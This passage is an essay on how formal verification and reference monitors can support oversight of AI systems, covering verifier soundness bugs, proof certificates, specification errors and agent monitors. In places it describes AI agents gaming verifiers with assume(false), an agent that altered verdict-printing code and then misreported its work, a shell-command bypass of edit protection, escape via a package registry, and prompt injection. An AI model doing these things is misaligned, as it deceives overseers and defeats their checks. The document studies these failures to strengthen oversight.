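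Philipp knows of three such errors in the version of Verus used for the project. Two involve recursive types that Verus should reject, and the other makes it treat two different expressions as equal. With any of them, an ordinary-looking program can "prove" something false. In these cases, Z3 correctly solves the query it receives, but Verus has generated the wrong query.

The Boogie verifier, which translates Boogie code into formulas for a solver, did better in *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics* (2025), where it never accepted an incorrect program. The testers generated random programs and ran each one on a model of the language to learn whether it was correct. The result is only moderately reassuring, because solvers usually fail on unusual formulas that random programs rarely produce. An AI system rewarded for passing the verifier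 would have a reason to look for those formulas.

A model might find an easier exploit before it finds a soundness bug. Philipp cites a model that learned to insert the command `assume(false)`, which makes Verus assume a false statement and therefore accept everything after it as proved. An overseer can search for this command and reject any program that contains it, but Philipp's own search tool missed one in an included file with an unusual extension.

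Errors can also enter after the proof, when the verified code is compiled. A compiler bug, like Thompson's compiler backdoor, would not be visible in the verified source code. Several groups have fuzzed Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and its compiler.

Testers can also use examples with known answers to check verifiers that compare two programs. *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool* describes tests of Alive2, which checks whether one version of a function can safely replace another. The tester makes a small change to a function, runs both versions, and keeps the pair only if their results differ. Alive2 must then reject the replacement.

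Donaldson and colleagues tested commercial tools that chip designers use to check that two circuit descriptions are equivalent. They gave the tools complicated designs that were equivalent to trivial ones by construction. Sometimes a tool wrongly reported that the two designs differed and showed which value it had calculated for the complicated one. This seemingly harmless error led the testers to a soundness bug. When they asked the tool to prove that the complicated design produced that value, it would accept the false claim.

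Donaldson, however, is not fully convinced that bugs in verification tools are very dangerous in practice. This view may be right for programmers who verify only their own code.

Verus also relies on Rust's ordinary compiler, whose type checker is supposed to rule out many memory errors. Sim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound*, studied 30 reports of programs the type checker accepted but allegedly should have rejected. Some of these programs could misuse memory when run. One cause was the way Rust uses unstated facts to work out how long a reference to data stays valid.

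Most of the bugs had existed since the affected feature first appeared, so comparing compiler versions doesn't help much, because they tend to agree on the wrong answer. Earlier testing tools had found crashes in the compiler but no soundness bugs. Sim and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lack of a reliable way to tell which programs the compiler should reject.

### Certificates for "unsatisfiable"

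The remedy for a wrong "unsatisfiable" is to demand a certificate. Suppose *x* and *y* can each be true or false, and a formula requires all four of these lines:

1. x ∨ y
2. x ∨ ¬y
3. ¬x ∨ y
4. ¬x ∨ ¬y

A certificate that no values work needs only two more lines. Line 5 is x and cites lines 1 and 2: if x were false, line 1 would require y to be true and line 2 would require it to be false. Line 6 is a contradiction and cites lines 5, 3 and 4. Since x is true, line 3 requires y to be true, and line 4 requires it to be false. Each step lists the lines it uses, so the checker never has to search.

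Solvers for formulas like this one have produced certificates for years. Certifying the results of SMT solvers is harder because they also reason about arithmetic, data types and statements about all numbers. Philipp had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, extend Z3 to write certificates and build verified programs to check them. The agents also wrote a validator for the last stage of Verus's translation. It recalculates the formula Verus should have sent to Z3 and compares it with the one Verus sent.

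The system certified and validated all 3,726 solver queries from 20 Rust packages. Two separately written checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and a third checker handled the other 16, which involved calculations on individual bits. Verus took about 23 minutes to verify the packages, and the extra checks added about 22. Doubling the time seems reasonable, since it removes the need to trust Z3.

The perfect coverage is less impressive because none of the packages came from outside the project. Seventeen were Philipp's own examples, and the other three were certificate checkers that the agents had written in Rust for different kinds of solver. The system cannot certify questions about strings, for instance. It also doesn't check the earlier stages of Verus's translation, so it would certify the false proofs caused by the three Verus bugs.

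Certificates also create new opportunities for error. The established checker drat-trim reads the number 010 as 8, following a convention in some programming languages that a leading zero marks a number in base 8. It therefore accepts a one-line proof that the formula "variable 8 is true and variable 010 is false" is contradictory. If 010 is read normally, as 10, both parts of the formula can be true.

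A certificate can also be a correct proof about the wrong problem. Users of SMT solvers can state an assumption, withdraw it and state another. A new solver called Sundance ignored the withdrawals. When a user assumed *x* = 1, withdrew that assumption and then assumed *x* = 2, Sundance answered "unsatisfiable" and supplied a valid proof that *x* cannot be both. A verified checker accepted the proof. To prevent this, the checker has to read the original problem instead of relying on the solver's version.

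Philipp's validator had a similar problem during development. It reported complete success through six rounds of review, although four of them found serious faults. In one case, the validator and a checker read the same specially made symbol differently, so a false claim passed both. The agents' own tests had missed this fault.

A person was meant to review the specifications, about 5,100 lines, but nobody read the roughly 130,000 lines of proofs and code that the agents wrote. Philipp therefore also planted faults to see which the system would catch. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the ordinary software that kept the agents within the rules had six gaps. For example, it stopped them from changing a protected specification with an editing tool but not with a simple shell command. In an earlier trial, an agent playing the attacker had altered the code that prints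 the verdict, then reported that it had created nothing. The change allowed the checker to print "verified" after rejecting a proof.

### A faulty checker inside Linux

Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into its kernel, but checks each one for safety first. The analysis tracks each quantity separately. If a safe program stores two records in an 800-byte buffer, the analysis finds that the second record starts between bytes 0 and 800 and is between 0 and 800 bytes long. It therefore calculates that the record could end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

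The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) was designed to get such programs accepted. When the analysis fails, the solver cvc5, running outside the kernel, writes a proof that the bad case is impossible. A checker inside the kernel, about 5,000 lines of C, then accepts or rejects the proof. This is proof-carrying code, and a single mistake in the checker could compromise the whole machine.

Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in that checker while writing a formal description of it. For some steps, it accepted the conclusion without checking anything. These steps made up 7.2% of all the steps in the certificates for BCF's own test programs. Those certificates were valid, so the programs loaded as they should and the omission had no visible effect.

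Another bug was in a rule for comparing products: if *a* is positive, then *y* × *a* is less than *x* × *a* exactly when *y* is less than *x*. This is true of ordinary whole numbers, but a computer's numbers have a limited size. A signed 8-bit number can only go from −128 to 127, so 64 × 2 wraps round to −128. That makes 64 × 2 less than 0 × 2, and the rule then wrongly implies that 64 is less than 0. Cai and colleagues used this error to build a 13-step certificate that the checker accepted as proof of any claim. They noticed the problem only when they tried to prove the rule correct and could not.

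Their replacement, Keel, comes with a proof in Lean that it accepts a certificate only if the bad case is impossible. They also proved that it uses memory safely and that its running time grows at most linearly with input size. In tests, it accepted every certificate the old checker accepted except the forgeries. It also accepted 16 valid ones the old checker had rejected, and was 1.3 times as fast overall. Connecting the C code to its description in Lean took more than 52,000 lines of proof, which AI tools helped write. Users still have to trust the C compiler, the mathematical model of C, and the part of Linux that decides what needs proving.

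### Proofs of computations that never happened

Zero-knowledge proofs have a similar weakness. They let someone show that a program produced a certain output without revealing the private data it used, and some people use them to authorise payments. Special compilers turn the program into a list of equations that every genuine run must satisfy. If a compiler leaves out an equation, the proof system still accepts genuine runs but may also accept a fabricated one.

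Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues (2026), in *Lie to Me*, test for soundness bugs by combining two genuine runs of a program. In one of their examples, a program returns 42 for the input 1 and 123 for the input 0. They take the input from the first run and the output from the second, and mix the intermediate values. The result falsely claims that the program returned 123 for the input 1, so the system should reject it. A system called Noir accepted it because its equations didn't connect a point on a curve with a marker recording whether the point was at infinity.

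The method found 13 bugs in four systems, and seven of them affected soundness. One of the Noir bugs earned a $70,000 reward. With the same testing budget, an older method that used only genuine runs exposed none of the failures that the mixed runs revealed. BCF's honest certificates had the same limitation when used as tests, since only a false proof can show that a checker accepts too much.

### Verifying neural networks

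A network verifier tries to prove that a neural network's output stays acceptable for every input in some range. It might show that no small change to the pixels of a particular photograph can make the network misidentify it. These tools work directly on the network's weights, unlike Guaranteed Safe AI, which mostly checks what a network produces.

Many of them reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round. Suppose part of a network calculates

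$$(x + 100{,}000{,}000) - 100{,}000{,}000$$

for values of *x* between 1 and 2. In exact arithmetic the result is *x*, so a verifier can prove that it is always at least 1. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits, so adding *x* to 100,000,000 changes nothing and the result is 0. The proof is correct, but the running network breaks the property. Verifiers can allow for rounding, and the developers of one called PyRAT say that it does so on ordinary processors.

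*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes how rounding has also caused trouble for the field's annual competition. The organisers used to accept counterexamples that broke the problem's conditions by a small margin, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to start from an input that met the conditions exactly. A tool still got full points if the output missed the conditions by no more than 0.0001, but such a counterexample no longer counted against tools that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on which software runs the network.

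A tool must produce a counterexample when it reports that a property fails, but it doesn't have to supply a certificate when it reports that a property holds. If a property is wrongly reported to hold, the mistake normally comes to light only if a competitor finds a counterexample. The penalty is then 150 points, compared with 10 points for a correct answer. Claude did most of the work on the second-place tool, vibecheck, over two months, so the lack of certificates already matters for judging AI-written verifiers.

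Two of the competition's test sets address this. SAT ReLU contains small networks built from 100 logical formulas with known answers, and half of the problems have a counterexample. SoundnessBench has 60 problems, some with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. A verifier is wrong if it declares a property with a counterexample proved, even if no competitor can find the counterexample.

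The networks in the competition range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. Even a fairly small language model, with 8 billion, is nearly sixty times larger than the biggest of them. Size is not the only difficulty. One image classifier, trained to be easier to verify, labels 84% of its test images correctly, but a leading verifier could prove for only 66% of the images that the label would stay correct after tiny changes to the pixels.

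The properties are also much narrower than most of what an overseer wants to know. In one set of problems, a chatbot must say that it isn't human when a user asks. A language model turns each question into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters then decides whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human. The verifier checks only the small network, and only for lists close to those of known questions. If someone asks in an unexpected way and the language model produces a very different list, the proof doesn't apply.

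## Whether a checked statement says what people meant

A verifier that never makes a mistake still proves only the statement it receives. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger that this statement differs from what people intended "specification risk", and leave it to people to handle. Kang and Kim also include adequate definitions among the four conditions on which any safety proof depends.

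The difference can be tiny. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, includes this attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Suppose Fermat's Last Theorem is written in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all a, b and c in ℕ and all n ≥ 3. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's ℕ includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

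Nobody could prove that version, so someone would probably notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone remembers to exclude zero but types *a* twice, so the statement becomes that aⁿ + aⁿ never equals cⁿ. This is true, and a good student could prove it in a few lines, because the proof only needs the fact that the *n*th root of 2 is not a fraction. Lean would accept the proof, and a hurried reader might think that Lean had checked Fermat's Last Theorem.

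### Thirteen million lines of proof and one line to read

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the real theorem. It took them 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the only mathematical input from people was occasional instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, about what to work on next.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote only one line during the run, the statement of the theorem. The proof has about 13 million lines of Lean. The agents wrote and checked the statements of the intermediate theorems and proved them, building on Mathlib and earlier Lean projects.

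The agents also had to define many advanced concepts that Mathlib lacked, such as modular curves. Nobody needs to check those definitions to trust the result, because the final statement uses only positive whole numbers, addition and powers. If an agent had defined a modular curve wrongly, either a later step would have failed or the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would still have been valid but used a nonstandard concept. Comparator confirmed that the agents had proved the intended statement. When Anthropic's team built the whole proof as a single Lean project, the build also derived Mathlib's own version of the theorem, which rules out the possibility that one of the project's own definitions had weakened the result.

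People who want to reuse parts of the proof have more to read. The files contain theorems named after Mazur, Ribet and other mathematicians, but each covers only the cases the proof needed. The project's documentation warns against citing any of them as the general theorem.

The run also gives some idea of how well AI systems audit statements. Before agents tried to prove an intermediate statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, and they caught several false ones early. On the last morning, though, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma. Another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case the reviewer had only argued about. That evening, about an hour and a half before the proof was complete, a reviewing agent withdrew its approval of another lemma because it had cancelled a multiplication on the wrong side.

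Those errors could only waste time, since no agent could have proved a false lemma from true ones. But if an error had made the final statement too easy, agents could still have proved it, so it helps that people can read that statement in a few seconds.

### A statement that takes 5,600 lines

A finite simple group is a basic building block of symmetry. The classification of finite simple groups sorts them all into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

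Staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents that translated the 15,000-page proof of the classification of finite simple groups into Lean in 24 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives the length of the Lean proof as 43.1 million lines and lists 34 noteworthy places where the agents had to depart from the published record. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe the most serious in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. It was a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which they avoided by another route. The formal proof is therefore probably more reliable than the printed one.

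The statement is much harder to check than that of Fermat's Last Theorem because it has to name every group on the list, and Mathlib does not yet define most of the sporadic groups. The essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines by Xena's count, all in a library that AI systems wrote. That is one line for every 7,700 lines of proof, so checking the definitions instead of the proof saves an enormous amount of reading, if somebody does check them. As of mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

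He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement says what was meant is that Axiom's code proves it. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, had mistakenly described some other group, the real Monster would be a simple group missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and nobody could prove it (assuming Lean is sound).

This reasoning rules out a list that is too short, but not one that is too broad. If the definition of the Monster accepted every group with the same number of elements, the real Monster would still meet it and the theorem would still be true, but the theorem would no longer identify the Monster.

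*A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) could be used for a check in the other direction. Höhn constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups in Lean, not including the Monster, and proves that each is simple and how many elements it has. If someone proved that Axiom's definitions describe the same groups as his, an error in one set of definitions could remain only if the other set shared it.

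Some statements are longer still. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, proposed for a collection that Google DeepMind maintains, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib.

### When the paper and the proof differ

A proof can pass a checker without proving the claim it is published with. OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematical papers included Lean code for 290 theorems, and Xena counts about 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the files matched the papers' main theorems, but a reader who took "checked in Lean" to mean that they did would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

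A Lean proof can state the right theorem but use a different argument from the written proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and concludes that the two do not correspond. Lean only checks whether the translation proves the formal theorem, so an AI system translating a proof can replace a bad step with a good one and leave the bad step in the paper. The theorem is still proved if its formal statement is right, but an overseer who reads an AI system's explanation of why a plan is safe should not treat an accompanying Lean proof as support for the explanation.

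Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Turing's theorem, this result rules out only a single method that works in every case. People can still settle what a particular sentence means, often by asking whoever wrote it.

People make translation mistakes as well. The benchmark miniF2F, which researchers used for years to compare theorem provers, consists of competition problems that people stated both in ordinary language and formally. In 2025 Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh reported that the two versions differed for more than half of the problems, through simplifications as well as plain errors. In 2022 Yuhuai Wu and colleagues found that language models translated only about a quarter of the competition problems they tested perfectly. AI systems are clearly much better now, but the 38 incomplete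 files from October show that getting a proof accepted and stating the right theorem are separate skills.

An error in a definition also spreads when other people build on that definition. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026) describes a library of 16 million lines, based on a 7,500-page reference work on geometry, that researchers and AI agents can import into new proofs. A wrong definition there would affect every later statement that used it. Each Lean item has a tag linking it to the original passage, which at least makes the two easy to compare. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports formalization on this scale but warns that doing it badly in a rush to formalize everything would probably cause lasting damage.

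### A sorting function that does not sort

Suppose an overseer asks an AI system for a function that sorts a list of numbers, with a proof that the output is always in order. The shortest solution ignores the input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so the proof is correct and any sound checker will accept it.

The overseer can add requirements, but the first few each leave another way to cheat. Each row in this table includes the requirements from the rows above it.

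| The output must | A function that passes | Its output for 3, 1, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Be in order | Return an empty list | (empty) |
| Have the same length as the input | Return that many zeros | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Contain only numbers from the input | Repeat the smallest number | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Contain every number from the input | List each number once, then repeat the largest | 1, 2, 3, 3 |
| Contain each number as often as the input does | Sort the list | 1, 1, 2, 3 |

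The last row is the usual specification of sorting, and for plain numbers it allows only one output. It may still be too weak for a real task. If a company sorts an alphabetical staff list by pay grade, it may expect the names within each grade to stay in alphabetical order, which this specification does not require. The specification also sets no limit on how long the function can take.

An honest programmer would probably write a real sorting function whichever row was the specification, because they know what sorting means. An AI system rewarded for each accepted proof has a reason to write a function that just returns the empty list, if the specification allows it.

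### What verified software has got wrong

The best-known evidence that software verification works comes from attempts to break compilers. Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs, and used it to test C compilers for three years. In 2011 they reported that they had found more than 325 previously unknown bugs and that every compiler they tested had produced wrong machine code for at least one valid program.

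CompCert, a compiler verified in Coq, did far better than the others. According to kirancodes.me, the study found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation passes, but found some in its unverified front end, the part that first reads the source code. Yang's team had used about six years of processor time to search for bugs.

The study also found a fault in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has a 16-bit field for a number. The model set no limit on the number, so CompCert could generate an instruction with a number that did not fit. The proof was correct for the processor in the model. In practice the assembler, an ordinary tool that runs after the compiler, rejected the bad instruction.

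The developers of seL4, the verified operating-system core that Paulson used against De Millo and colleagues, state that their original 2009 proof assumed the C compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware all worked correctly. Later proofs removed the compiler from this list on some processors. The original proof took about 200,000 lines of Isabelle to cover about 8,700 lines of C. The specification was about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the program, so reading it instead of the program saved much less work than reading the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem instead of its proof.

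In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers must stay consistent even when messages are lost or delayed. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified code to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols, which are hard to get right by hand.

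The same pattern appears in lean-zip, a file-compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified. One of its main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte always gives back the original. This would also be true of a library that copied the file unchanged in both directions, so lean-zip's further proofs about the compression format are important. The theorem also applies only to files that lean-zip compressed, which excludes the files an attacker would send.

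Gopinathan had a Claude agent attack the library without telling it that the code was verified. In more than 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It also found a 156-byte archive that crashed the program because its listed size was several exabytes. The code that opens archives tried to reserve that much memory without checking whether the size was real. Nobody had proved anything about that code, so the fault was a missing requirement.

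The second fault was the overflow in Lean's runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. When *n* was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped round to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and let the program write far more. Every Lean program that sets aside memory for an array of bytes relied on this code. No proof about lean-zip could have revealed the problem, because any such proof depended on the runtime working correctly.

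### Errors in libcrux's specification

In most of these cases the specification was correct but incomplete. In Libcrux, a library of cryptographic code from the company Cryspen, the specification itself had errors. Libcrux implements ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key that even a quantum computer should not be able to work out. In *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* (2024), Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues explained how they had proved an early version correct.

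Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, assessed such proofs in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* in February 2026, after outsiders had reported several bugs in the company's libraries. Bhargavan (2026) wrote that bugs had repeatedly turned up in unverified wrappers and platform-specific code, while large verified components stayed free of them. He added that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. He had also worked on HACL\*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source. In nine years of use, its developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs.

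Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* gave three examples in response. Symbolic Software publishes a competing ML-KEM implementation and was already in a public quarrel with Cryspen, but anyone can check the examples with a calculator.

The first concerns a step that turns a small *d*-bit number *x* back into a larger one. The standard defines the result as

$$\text{round}\left(\frac{3329\,x}{2^d}\right)$$

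A programmer can round a division to the nearest whole number by adding half the divisor before dividing, then dropping the remainder. The divisor here is $2^d$, so with *d* = 4 the number to add is 8. Libcrux's specification instead added 1,664, the right number for a neighbouring formula that divides by 3,329. For *x* = 0 the correct result is (0 + 8)/16, which rounds down to 0, but the specification gave (0 + 1,664)/16 = 104.

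In the second error, the specification added two lists of numbers without first converting them to the same form, a little like adding euros to dollars. The third error was a lemma stating that certain numbers always fit in a single bit, though they can be as large as 4,095.

In the first two cases, the program that people run had the right formulas. An attempt at a complete proof would have failed and exposed the error in the definition, because a program that returns 0 does not meet a specification that requires 104. Symbolic Software argues that even complete proofs would only have shown the program to be correct against the wrong definition, which therefore cannot be right. The mistakes survived because Cryspen's build settings made the proof tool accept the relevant modules without checking them, some of them because they were slow to check. The project's status page still listed these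 modules as fully verified.

Proving a program against its specification can therefore expose errors in either one, provided that the two don't contain the same mistakes and that somebody runs the proof. In his article, which predates these three reports, Bhargavan said that Cryspen had begun revising its documentation to describe its guarantees more exactly.

Within days, Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) reported a fourth error, a wrong description of a multiplication instruction on Intel chips, in the part of the library that handles digital signatures. The proofs took this description as an axiom, and a false axiom can undermine any proof that uses it, much as one bad rule ruined the toy checker.

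In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi, who works at Symbolic Software, found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects differed in how consistently they documented their proofs and reran them after each change. An overseer can require consistent documentation and reruns without understanding cryptography.

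### What the processor does in the background

A program can also meet a good specification and leak secrets through effects that the model leaves out. Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits a shortcut in almost all modern processors. Take a program with a list *a* of 16 entries and a longer list *b*:

```
if i < 16:
    x = a[i]
    y = b[512 * x]
```

A verifier can prove that the program never uses an entry beyond the end of *a*. But the comparison may be slow, so a processor predicts the result and carries on without waiting for it.

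1. An attacker runs the program many times with small values of *i*, and the processor comes to expect that the check will pass.
2. The attacker then sets *i* to 1,000. The processor guesses wrongly and reads position 1,000, where another part of memory holds a secret value, say 42.
3. It uses the 42 to fetch an entry from *b*, which puts that entry in the cache, a small store of recently used data.
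4. The comparison finishes, and the processor discards *x* and *y* as if nothing had happened. The entry stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times how long it takes to read each possible entry of *b*. The one for 42 is faster than the rest.

The proof remains valid. A typical model describes a processor by its registers and main memory, as Appel and colleagues did for the Sparc, and the processor restored both. The secret leaked through the cache and timing, which the model omits.

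Cryptographers have long known about simpler timing leaks and have tools against them. The slides for *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, an OpenSSL Conference talk about libcrux, describe an automatic check that stops the source code from branching on a secret, comparing secrets or using one to choose a position in memory. While verifying its own code, Cryspen's team discovered KyberSlash, a timing leak in several other implementations. Those implementations divided secret numbers, and the time a division takes can depend on the numbers. According to the slides, the check does not prevent leaks that a compiler introduces or attacks on the chip's inner workings.

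Researchers can add caches and the processor's guessing to their models, but they then have to find out how a particular chip behaves, and manufacturers publish few of the details. A proof in the larger model would still not cover any effect that researchers discover later.

### Testing a specification

People can test a specification before anyone writes a program to meet it, by checking whether it accepts outputs they know are wrong. For the input 3, 1, 2, 1 again, there are 81 lists of four numbers that use only 1, 2 and 3, and exactly one is the correct output. "Be in order" accepts 15 of the 81, including 14 wrong ones. Adding "contain every number from the input" leaves 2 wrong answers, and requiring the right number of copies leaves none. A tester can tell from the first count that the specification is weak, and can see what is missing by looking at the wrong lists it accepted.

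Testing against known right answers is just as useful. A single test that a compressed 0 decompresses to 0 would have exposed the wrong constant in libcrux. Symbolic Software's *Crucible* (2026) is a set of tests for ML-KEM and its sister standard for signatures, with each test labelled with the section of the standard it checks. The firm ran it on 15 implementations, including libcrux. *Crucible* tests programs, but the same tests could be run on an executable specification.

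The equivalent for a mathematical statement is to try small cases and prove things that should follow from it. Setting *a*, *b* and *c* to 0 and *n* to 3 immediately exposes the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Höhn checked definitions in the same way, with proofs about the size of each group. Anthropic's derivation of Mathlib's statement compares two versions written by different people.

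Testers should also check that a theorem's conditions can be met. A proof that "every tank with a negative capacity is safe" is correct but worthless, because no such tank exists. During the Fermat run, a Claude agent noticed that one statement's assumptions might be impossible to satisfy for most values of one of its variables. It then confirmed that the statement was true anyway.

All these tests depend on someone having an expectation to compare with the formal text. They work well for sorting and for ML-KEM, where people agree on the right answers or a published standard gives them. They would not have helped with lean-zip's archive code unless someone had first thought to ask what happens when a file's stated size is wrong. An AI system that did not write the specification can suggest such questions, and Gopinathan's agent found the answer to that one overnight.

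## How much of an overseer's judgment can be written as rules

A sorting function has one job, so people can hope to specify it completely. An AI agent that handles someone's email does different work every day, and its owner could not specify in advance what counts as doing it well. But the owner can usually name some things the agent must never do, and an ordinary program can enforce those prohibitions while the agent works.

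### A program between the agent and the world

A reference monitor is a fixed program that examines each action before it takes effect and either permits or blocks it. Operating systems use reference monitors to control which files a user can open, and a firewall does the same job for network traffic. A monitor can block an attempt to delete a protected file when it occurs, so it doesn't have to predict whether a program will ever make one. Turing's theorem rules out a general method for making that prediction.

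Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program run and stop it. In one of his examples, a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor has to record only whether the program has read a file. If the program has read one and then tries to send a message, the monitor ends the run. It permits everything else.

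Any rule that such a monitor can enforce has to meet three conditions:

1. The rule judges each run by itself, without regard to what the program would have done in other circumstances.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
3. A run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call rules like this safety properties. If Γ is the set of acceptable runs and σ is any run, then

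$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \ \Rightarrow\ \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma$$

where σ[..i] is the first *i* steps of the run and τ is any way of continuing from there. In other words, a bad run goes wrong at a definite step, and the monitor can intervene at that step.

Some things that an owner wants have no such step. "The agent eventually answers every customer" is one, because an agent that has not answered yet might still answer tomorrow. Schneider gives a similar example about payment. A monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver. (A monitor that can hold actions back, and not just stop the run, can do a little more. It could keep the payment until the customer has received the service.)

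Confidentiality fails the first condition. Suppose an agent learns that its company is about to be sold and then writes to a friend of the owner to suggest lunch on Friday. The message reveals nothing if the agent would have suggested Friday anyway. But if it would have suggested Thursday had there been no sale, a friend who knows the code learns about the sale. The monitor observes the same run in both cases. It can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule, such as banning all messages after the agent reads about the sale, but that rule also blocks harmless messages.

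A monitor can't enforce some safety properties. "Answer every complaint within 24 hours" meets all three conditions, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) therefore separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. An email agent's monitor can prevent outgoing messages, but it can only observe incoming ones and the passing of time.

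### Closing every route

A monitor's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through it, a requirement that security engineers call complete mediation. Schneider points out that his rule against sending works only if somebody has found all the ways the program can send a message, including some "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An AI agent may be able to send a message through a calendar invitation, a shared document, a web form or even a request for a web address that contains the message. A monitor that checks only the email tool would miss all of these.

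A safer design permits a short list of actions and blocks everything else, including anything its designers forgot to consider. But this would not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July, because they escaped through the package registry, which they were permitted to use.

The agent also must not be able to alter the monitor or anything the monitor relies on. If a rule allows any recipient in the address book and the agent can add entries, the agent can get around the rule by adding a recipient.

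### An email agent that can't write to strangers

A rule against writing to unknown addresses takes a few lines of Python:

```
def permit(action, address_book):
    if action.kind == "send":
        return all(a in address_book for a in action.recipients)
    return action.kind in ("read", "search", "draft")
```

Here the recipients include anyone copied or blind-copied, only the owner can edit the address book, and the agent has no other way to reach the outside world. Anna and Ben are colleagues whose addresses are in the book.

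| What the agent does | What the monitor does |
|---|---|
| Sends the customer list to a stranger because a web page told it to | Blocks it |
| Writes to anna@examp1e.com, with a digit 1 in place of the letter l | Blocks it |
| Copies a stranger into a message to Ben | Blocks it |
| Answers a question from a new customer | Blocks it, although the owner would want the answer sent |
| Sends Ben's medical certificate to Anna | Permits it |
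| Writes to a mailing list that includes outsiders | Permits it |
| Tells Anna that a supplier has agreed to a price, when it has refused | Permits it |
| Leaves Anna's urgent question unanswered | Nothing, because there is no action to examine |

As long as the monitor works correctly, it doesn't matter why the agent tried to write to a stranger. The agent might have made a mistake or followed instructions that somebody hid in a web page, which is called prompt injection. A program that compares characters will catch the false Anna's digit 1, which a tired person could easily miss.

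How much approval work the rule requires depends on the job. The owner of a personal assistant might have to approve a few messages to new people each week. At a sales desk where 80 of 100 daily replies go to new customers, someone would have to approve those 80, so the rule would save little work.

More rules would close some of the gaps. The monitor could look up who is on a mailing list, or keep a list of permitted readers for each document. Like any specification, these lists can contain errors, but an owner can read and correct them.

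The misleading message is much harder to stop. A rule could require every price in a message to match one in the accounts, which would catch an invented figure. But the agent could instead write, "The supplier answered our offer this morning," and leave Anna to assume that the answer was yes. The sentence is true, and it misleads her only because of what she is likely to conclude. To block it, the monitor would have to predict her conclusion, which calls for a learned guardrail like Bengio's rather than a fixed rule.

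### Tracking where data came from

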